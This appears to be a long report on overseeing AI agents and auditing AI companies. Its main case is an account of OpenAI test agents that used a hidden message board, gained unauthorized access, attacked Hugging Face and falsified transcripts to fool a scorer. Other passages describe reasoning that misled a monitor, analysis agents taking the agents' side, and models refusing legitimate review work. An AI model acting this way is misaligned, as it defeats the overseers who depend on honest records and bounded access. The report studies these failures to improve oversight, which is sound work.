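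Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff also had warnings before the break-in. The table tracks each warning, using the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July security response were unaware of the message board |
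| 27 June | A security tool flagged activity that responders traced to one of the tests and to a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
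| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked its agents to the break-in |

The missing monitor was a gap in the structural checks. The warnings of May and June failed at steps that depended on people, and more monitoring alone would not have fixed those failures. On 27 June the tool worked and people investigated, but they let the test continue.

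The July response dealt with part of the problem. Engineers blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access and removed a shared password. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the message board, but the leaders of the response did not understand what the agents had been using it for. Agents set up a new one on 8 July.

The alert of 19 July came eight days after agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders linked the two attacks a day later, when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Meanwhile, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face.

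### A claim made in hindsight

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then looked for reasons to continue.

But OpenAI made this claim after it knew what to look for. During its investigation, it had improved its monitoring techniques specifically to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised in those weeks, and a team that receives many false alarms may not act on a real one. An alert also has to lead to a decision to stop, which the alert of 27 June did not.

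Anthropic ran a similar test after discovering that Claude models had gained access to real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. Auto mode's checker would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. A new monitor that reads reasoning after the fact would have missed the one that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. This reasoning misled the monitor, a risk Davies and Bearman had warned about.

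OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Reasoning monitors must now run on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers all work with tools. OpenAI is adding sensors on the machines that run the agents, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and automatic probes that test whether the controls still work. It has also written new escalation rules.

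### The investigation as an audit

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and worked under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

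The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

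The investigation shows why it matters who chooses an auditor's sample. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample probably leaves out many agents that used the message board but did not join the attack. The investigators noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back. For the last visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for any agent that had used the message board in the relevant week. The investigators then significantly expanded and revised their report.

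From the larger sample, the investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they thought it would help the group learn how to cheat on the test.

OpenAI and the investigators had fixed the scope in advance. It consisted of seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July:

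- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour, a question that OpenAI added

The agreement excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

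The late-May warning and the alert of 19 July both fall outside the agreed dates, so the investigators audited the agents but not the people and monitors that should have overseen them. The public knows about the three failures of oversight mainly from OpenAI, which engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. The audit was narrow by the standard of Brundage and colleagues, who want audits to cover a company's internal use of AI, its security practices and the way it makes safety decisions.

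OpenAI's own report leaves gaps too. It omits the exact prompt the agents received, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators only outline the instructions, saying that each agent was told to use one particular weakness in the target program and warned that any other approach would fail.

### An incomplete and partly false record

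To test whether their transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their sample had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, so the record contained only a little over 90% of that activity. Agents had also exchanged some messages elsewhere. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

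At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none, but they can't rule them out, since a skilful falsification would be hard to recognise. When agents explained why they wanted to tamper with transcripts, they always wrote about fooling the scorer, not people. This motive may matter for judging the model, but a false entry will still mislead an auditor who relies on it, and a hash chain would only have preserved the false entries.

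OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless the investigators received a different kind of record. Neither report explains the discrepancy. Without the outside investigation, readers would have had no reason to question OpenAI's statement.

### Analysts that took the agents' side

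Three people could not have read the record themselves, because most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would have taken one reader more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, so the pace of the audit depended on the company's cooperation. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but the excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and they often had to accept the agents' conclusions.

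Some of those conclusions were wrong. One analysis agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The software that searched for falsified entries missed some by the agent that had started the message board.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first may have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

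The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the evidence, although it was one of the models under investigation and had run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They found no case of an analysis agent lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Repeating the analyses with another company's model would at least have shown where the two models disagreed. Still, Wijk and colleagues are probably right that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

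### How reliably AI can audit AI

In October, Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) took up this problem. METR had collected transcripts from models working on its benchmark tasks, and human reviewers had labelled the transcripts for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave these transcripts to five models, including GPT-5 and the newer GPT-6 Astra, and compared the five models' verdicts with the human labels.

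At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and around 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. The sandbagging was mostly artificial, because researchers had typically told a model to sabotage the task and then removed that instruction from its reasoning. Real sandbagging may be harder or easier to detect.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts at all. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have overcome the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so they could compare results. An investigator with two days on site could lose time to such a refusal. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters.

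Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. A calculation with their rounded figures shows why. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain sandbagging. An AI auditor that catches 80% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 80 runs with sandbagging and 495 without it. People would have to read 575 transcripts to find those 80, and the auditor would still miss 20.

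The same 575 flags can give a good estimate of the total number of bad runs. If none of the 10,000 runs were bad, false alarms would produce 500 flags. Each bad run raises the expected number of flags by 0.75 (0.80 minus 0.05), so dividing the extra 75 flags by 0.75 gives 100 bad runs, which is correct. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 5.5% on the new transcripts, the AI auditor would flag about 625 runs, and the same calculation, which assumes 5%, would give about 166 bad runs.

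These tests measure whether a model can recognise a known type of misbehaviour. The investigators at OpenAI already knew their transcripts were full of misbehaviour and needed to find out what had happened and why. A model that flags a transcript correctly may still summarise it misleadingly. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether a model judges other models from the same company fairly.

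An AI-run search can also miss part of the record. In July, Anthropic used one to find security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

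### Access, redactions and the precedent

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their work and state whether the removals mattered. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed its emphasis and tone.

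Critics objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow. Some argued that an investigation isn't independent if its subject can delete passages from the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They wanted outsiders to have editorial independence and access like that of the US agency that investigates air accidents.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident. They write that this influenced their judgement as they drafted and edited the report and discussed redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Such pressure is more likely to soften a report than to harden it, so readers have reason to suspect that any bias favours OpenAI.

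The investigation's terms only partly met the definition of an independent audit. OpenAI did not dictate the findings, and the report includes unwelcome ones, such as the falsified transcripts. But the company influenced the questions, set the dates, supplied the data and could withhold evidence. Readers have to trust the investigators' assurance that the missing passages would not change the conclusions.

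The best argument for treating the investigation as a precedent is that OpenAI might otherwise have relied solely on its own inquiry. It brought in outside investigators while that inquiry was still under way, gave them the agents' unedited reasoning, and provided more data when they reported gaps. Wijk and colleagues call this an excellent precedent, and future investigators can use their detailed list of limitations when negotiating terms.

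Later agreements have gone further. In September, Anthropic reported that METR would investigate Anthropic's four incidents for at least eight weeks. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. METR has also made its own proposal for access.

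Wider access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. Anthropic had a similar right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

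## Written procedures: where checks sit in an organisation

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, warnings inside OpenAI either didn't reach the right people or didn't lead anyone to stop the tests. A written procedure can specify in advance whom people must tell, who may stop the work and what happens if nobody answers, though it can't make people more observant.

Each check needs an owner who keeps its rules up to date. It also needs a process for exceptions, because people will otherwise invent their own. The person who receives an alert needs the authority and time to act on it.

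### A procedure for the invoice agent

Suppose the furniture maker's office consists of two clerks (Marsh and Oduya), a finance manager, an IT administrator and a managing director. They might divide the decisions about the invoice agent like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Write the payment rules | Finance manager | Includes examples of payments to allow and refuse |
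| Install the rules in the gate | IT administrator | Runs the examples before switching the rules on |
| Approve a change to the rules | Managing director | Before it takes effect, unless it only makes a rule stricter |
| Release a payment | The agent alone, up to £5,000 per supplier per week | Two people for anything larger, or if the account changed in the past 30 days |
| Respond to an alert | Clerk on duty; finance manager after 15 minutes | The payment stays on hold until someone answers |
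| Grant an exception | Finance manager | For one payment, with a written reason; the director reviews all exceptions monthly |
| Stop the agent | Anyone in the office | No permission needed |
| Restart the agent | Finance manager | Only after finding out what went wrong |

At 9:02 on Tuesday, the agent submits a request to change Northgate's account to 7716. The gate blocks the change because no call-back is logged, and it alerts Marsh. Marsh calls the number on file and hears a recorded message that Northgate's office is closed until Monday, but the invoice is due on Friday.

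Without a route for exceptions, Marsh would have to choose between paying late and using a workaround, such as calling the number printed on the invoice, which a fraudster may answer. Under this procedure, Marsh refers the case to the finance manager, who could grant an exception if there were other proof that the new account is genuine. There is none, so the manager holds the payment. The company may have to pay a late fee, but the fee is small compared with £18,400.

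On Monday, Northgate's bookkeeper says the account never changed. Marsh stops the agent immediately, because other invoices in the inbox may contain the same trick. The stop switch withdraws the agent's access to the payment tool and freezes every scheduled payment, since those payments would still go out if Marsh only closed the agent's window. The finance manager checks all changes to bank details from the past month, finds nothing else wrong and restarts the agent on Tuesday.

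Stopping the agent is deliberately easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary stop delays some invoices by a few hours, while restarting too early could lead to another fraudulent payment. Marsh also has a growing pile of unpaid invoices, which is a reason to let someone else decide when the agent is safe to use.

The finance manager needs a deputy with the same powers, or the procedure will fail the first time the manager goes on holiday. The monthly review of exceptions can also reveal a bad rule. If the manager waives the call-back every week for suppliers who never answer the phone, the company needs another way to confirm their accounts.

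### Separation of duties

Accountants try to arrange payments so that nobody can both commit a fraud and hide it. One person might request a payment, another approve it, and a third compare the accounts with the bank statement. This is called separation of duties. For an AI agent, it means separating the agent, its user and the owner of the rules.

The agent must not be able to edit the rules, as Anderson's tamperproof condition requires. But if Marsh both used the agent and owned the rules, Marsh would decide whether the call-back was really necessary on a morning with 60 invoices waiting, and could make the wrong decision without being dishonest.

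The software also has to enforce the separation. If the agent works under Marsh's login, the gate can't distinguish Marsh's approval from the agent's. An agent that controls Marsh's browser could click the approval button itself. The agent therefore needs its own account, and people should approve payments on a device it can't operate. A second agent shouldn't count as the second person, because the same planted text could mislead both agents.

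A business with only two people in the office can't separate every duty, but the owner can at least check the bank statement against the supplier list each month. Separation also fails if two people collude, or if each relies on the other's check. Marsh may check a payment less carefully because Oduya will check it next, while Oduya assumes Marsh has already checked it.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

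Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and AI agents are prone to something similar. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately set targets that no program could meet together, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

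Teams gave up more sepsis detection than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. The table shows their estimates across all five models, compared with the ordinary team.

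| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat for the team | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Safety document, written by the manager before dividing up the work | 15.2 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |
| Safety lead, one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 |

The safety lead could change any file, whoever had written it. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help. Peer review did not reliably help either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and nor did an instruction to report concerns to the manager. The manager could read the files but not edit them, which may be one reason reporting to it achieved so little.

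To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the advantage of a single agent from 24 points to 4, and the remainder could be chance. This supports the idea that teams did worse because they did these things less often, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not control which teams ran tests. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels.

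The safety document seems to have worked differently, probably just by making agents more cautious, since it didn't lead them to test more or find more problems.

The results were less clear on another task, building a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The safety lead and document together nearly closed the gap for every model except Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

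A company that runs a team of agents therefore has some reason to put one of them in charge of overall safety and let it change the others' work. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and in both programming tasks more safety meant a worse business result, so a safety lead may be harder to justify to a manager who has to pay for the extra treatment. The experiment is also weak evidence about human teams, although its result is consistent with the usual advice that a job that belongs to everyone needs one named owner.

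### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed what its staff must do when a monitor raises a severe alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any reasoning available.
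2. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity.
3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The pages go out at any hour, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so few companies could copy the whole system. But the rule takes almost no resources to adopt, and it makes staff show that an alert is false before they dismiss it. On 27 June, staff traced the suspicious activity to one of OpenAI's own tests and let it continue. If the system had rated that alert as severe, the new rule would have required more than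 knowing where the activity came from, because a known source doesn't make an alert false.

Much of the procedure still depends on people to answer the page, judge whether the alert is false and pause the run. In August, OpenAI was still building the software that would end a test if nobody responded, and it describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an end goal. Safety and security staff receive the same page as the research team, which matters because the team may have a reason to keep its own experiment running. OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but in August it did not publish who those people would be.

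Detection can also fail, because a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning (Fortune, 2026).

Thirty minutes can also be too long. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal information to the agents at 4:38 a.m. UTC. By 5:04, the agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board. If the alert had taken 30 minutes to arrive and staff had then investigated for the full 30 minutes allowed, they would not have paused the agents until 5:38. The rule therefore works best when the monitor can detect preparations for an attack, as OpenAI believes its current monitor would have done.

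The furniture maker can avoid this race because it can hold each payment at the gate until someone releases it. If a clerk misses an alert, the result is a late payment rather than a theft. OpenAI's agents take too many actions for people to approve each one, so the company's procedure has to stop work that is already under way.

### Controls that apply to the whole company

A company with hundreds of people using agents can't rely on each of them to choose safe settings. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three of Anthropic's customers control Claude Code.

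Gusto sends its agents' requests to tool servers through a company-run gateway. The gateway restricts which tools agents can use and inspects their prompts before auto mode's checker evaluates the action. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. It gives its engineers standard workflows and collects usage data. Its platform engineering manager also configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails.

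These controls differ in who can loosen them. An engineer at Gusto shouldn't be able to change the company's gateway from a personal settings file, but Nuro's engineers block commands in their own settings. Some teams at Garner Health adjust the instructions for auto mode's checker to make it more or less permissive. These teams know their work best, but they are also the ones a strict checker slows down. Claude Code offers managed settings, which an administrator installs and users can't override, but Vorwerck doesn't say whether the three companies use them.

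People at these companies also make their own, more cautious exceptions. A cloud engineer at Gusto turns auto mode off when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and by the time it finished at 5 a.m. it had proposed three code changes. Running it overnight is reasonable because colleagues can reject the proposed changes in the morning. An invoice agent could likewise prepare payments overnight, as long as it can't send them.

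Anthropic sells the product, selected the customers and published their accounts to promote auto mode. The accounts are useful as descriptions of how companies arrange their controls, but Vorwerck gives no figures on harmful actions that got through.

### Singapore's framework and levels of approval

Governments have begun to publish advice on these arrangements. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

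In its framework, IMDA asks organisations to limit what an agent can do, make people accountable for it, add technical controls and prepare users for their own responsibilities. Like Srinivasan and colleagues, IMDA warns that accountability can become diffuse when several parties are involved, so it recommends defining everyone's responsibilities, including those of outside suppliers. The furniture maker, for example, would need to agree with its software vendor on who must act if the gate stops working.

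The framework describes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | What the person does | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | A clerk approves each search and each email |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | A clerk approves every payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | A clerk approves payments above a set amount |
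| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing; may audit afterwards | A clerk reads last week's transcripts on Monday |

A limit based only on the amount would be a poor choice for this agent, because the change to account 7716 involves no money and so would not need approval. The company could instead set the level of checking by type of action, requiring approval for every change of bank details and auditing invoice searches only occasionally.

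Some products already distinguish between kinds of approval. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in 2025, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person for a yes or no, or hand the action over so that the person can change its details. With the second option, a clerk could correct 7716 back to 2093 and let the rest of the work continue.

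A company may want to relax approvals once its agent has a good record. By the rule of three, 300 payments without a fault are still consistent with a fault rate of up to about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for £40 stationery orders but not for £18,400 timber invoices. A new model or tool makes the old record less relevant, so the rule owner should review the decision after each change.

### The EU's duties on oversight and logs

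The EU AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties, but only for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override or disregard the output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

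Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A clerk without the authority to stop the agent wouldn't meet this standard. Time is not on the list, although "support" could arguably include it.

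Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. As activeMind.legal reproduces the text, this duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. Both limits could leave auditors without the records they need. If the agent changed Northgate's details in September and the auditors arrived in April, a company that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted the record. If the software vendor held the logs, the company might never have had them. The company should settle log access and storage times in its contract with the vendor.

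None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that fall under EU safety law.

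An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside these categories, even though it can lose a lot of money. An agent that ranked job applicants for the same furniture maker would probably be covered if the company operated in the EU. The Singapore framework addresses any organisation that deploys agents, so it covers both cases, but it is voluntary.

### Testing whether a procedure works

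A company can satisfy much of this guidance with documents alone. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It prefers a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Of these, only the record can show that people followed the procedure.

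IMDA recommends auditing human oversight regularly, and its May revision suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. A very fast response can show that a check was skipped, since a clerk who approves a change of bank details in two seconds can't have phoned to verify it. But a ten-minute response doesn't show that the clerk made the call, and a low override rate is as ambiguous as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code.

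A drill gives better evidence. The managing director could plant a false invoice on a Friday afternoon while the finance manager is away, using an account the company controls so that no money can be lost. The director would record whether the gate refused the change, how long someone took to answer the alert, and whether the deputy knew how to stop the agent and freeze its scheduled payments. If the clerk called the number on the invoice, the director would know that the training had failed even though the written rule was correct.

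OpenAI could publish similar figures for its 30-minute rule, such as how many severe alerts its staff received, how quickly they answered and how often they paused the work. It gave none of these when it announced the rule. The rule is a sensible response to what went wrong in June, but outsiders can't yet tell whether staff follow it when an alert comes at night and pausing the experiment may waste days of expensive computing.

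## Proposals and legal duties for independent audits

An outside auditor would need to see the alert records, including any that embarrass the company, to check whether OpenAI's staff follow the 30-minute rule, and would need to be free to publish the result. The terms of the audit determine whether the auditor can do both, and companies call audits "independent" under very different terms.

### What makes an auditor independent

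Independence has at least six parts, which a reader can check separately. The table shows the usual arrangement for four kinds of auditor, though individual agreements vary.

| | Internal audit team | Hired outside firm | Non-profit evaluator | Public inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, in salaries | The company, in fees | Mostly donors | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry |
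| Who sets the scope | The head of audit, with the board's approval | The contract | The evaluator and the company, by negotiation | The inspector, within the law |
| Who picks the sample | The auditors | The auditors, within the contract | The evaluator, often from data the company supplies | The inspector |
| Who sees raw records | The auditors, in principle without limit | The auditors, where the contract allows | The evaluator, where the company agrees | The inspector, who can demand them |
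| Who may publish | Usually nobody; the report goes to the board | The company, unless the law requires publication | The evaluator, often after the company's redactions | The inspector, within secrecy laws |
| Who can require a correction | The board | The board; the auditor can only withhold approval | Nobody outside the company | The inspector |

An auditor can be strong in one respect and weak in another. The investigators at OpenAI in July took no fee, but the company supplied their data. An internal team might read every alert but never tell the public about any.

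METR's recent work shows how much the terms of independent audits can differ. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR asked donors for around $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, so it does not rely on fees from the companies it evaluates. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's report on its own models. They had only that report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find weak arguments in it but are unlikely to discover incidents the company left out.

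OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

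Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If an engineer mentioned that the night shift had ignored a severe alert, and Apollo had no log to prove it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, which is better than saying nothing but still leaves readers unsure what happened.

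Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the four agreements but considers them a step back from the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees.

### Internal audit

An internal audit team works for the organisation it audits but reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it checks. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have one. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that the companies building the most capable models should have one too, because outside tests of a model reveal little about the company that develops it.

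The head of the team, usually called the chief audit executive, ranks the company's risks and proposes an audit plan for the board to approve. Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine what a model can and will do, system-level audits examine technical controls such as logging and monitoring, and governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and on what information.

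Under this division, the missing monitor on OpenAI's security tests was a system-level fault, and the decision of 27 June to let the tests continue was a governance-level fault. Even a perfect audit of the model could have missed both. Governance-level audits are the cheapest and stay current the longest, but they can miss weak controls when a company's paperwork is good. Equifax, a credit agency, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it failed to patch a vulnerability it knew about.

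Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a company might release three more models before its next annual audit. They suggest auditing the riskiest areas more often after an incident, and keeping a team ready for unplanned reviews that take six to eight weeks.

They also recommend continuous auditing, in which software constantly tests controls and reports problems almost immediately. Unlike runtime monitoring, it examines the controls rather than the agent. For example, the software might check every hour that each running test has a monitor attached. Such a check could have exposed the gap at OpenAI before July if somebody had included the security tests in it. Continuous auditing is expensive to set up, needs specialists and access to sensitive data, and adds another automated system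 to oversee.

An in-house team knows the company well and can read sensitive material without taking it outside, but outsiders may doubt the team's independence. An auditor who came from a safety team could also have to examine controls they had helped to design, so the company would need a waiting period. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. But outside specialists don't always see the underlying evidence. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions.

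The proposal draws on auditing standards and experience in other industries, but nobody has yet measured whether internal audit prevents incidents at an AI company. Its effect also depends on the board, because the chief audit executive can tell the directors that a control has failed but can't stop them from releasing a model. A founder who dominates the board could ignore the report, and the public would probably never hear of it.

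### METR's proposals for deeper investigations

METR proposed a two-part assessment on 14 October 2026. The first part surveys the misbehaviour a company has already recorded, and the second tests whether that record understates the risk. METR asked for internal transcripts, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and enough computing power to process about 400 million input tokens a minute.

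The second part matters because companies largely decide what goes into the record. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI runs it. Without some estimate of what OpenAI's monitors miss, a reader can't tell whether there were only six reports because little went wrong or because little was noticed.

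The figure of 400 million tokens a minute matches the limit OpenAI granted the July investigators. At that rate, AI reviewers could read 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in less than four minutes.

OpenAI has accepted part of this approach. Under the November agreement, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records and set its own priorities, but only within that run.

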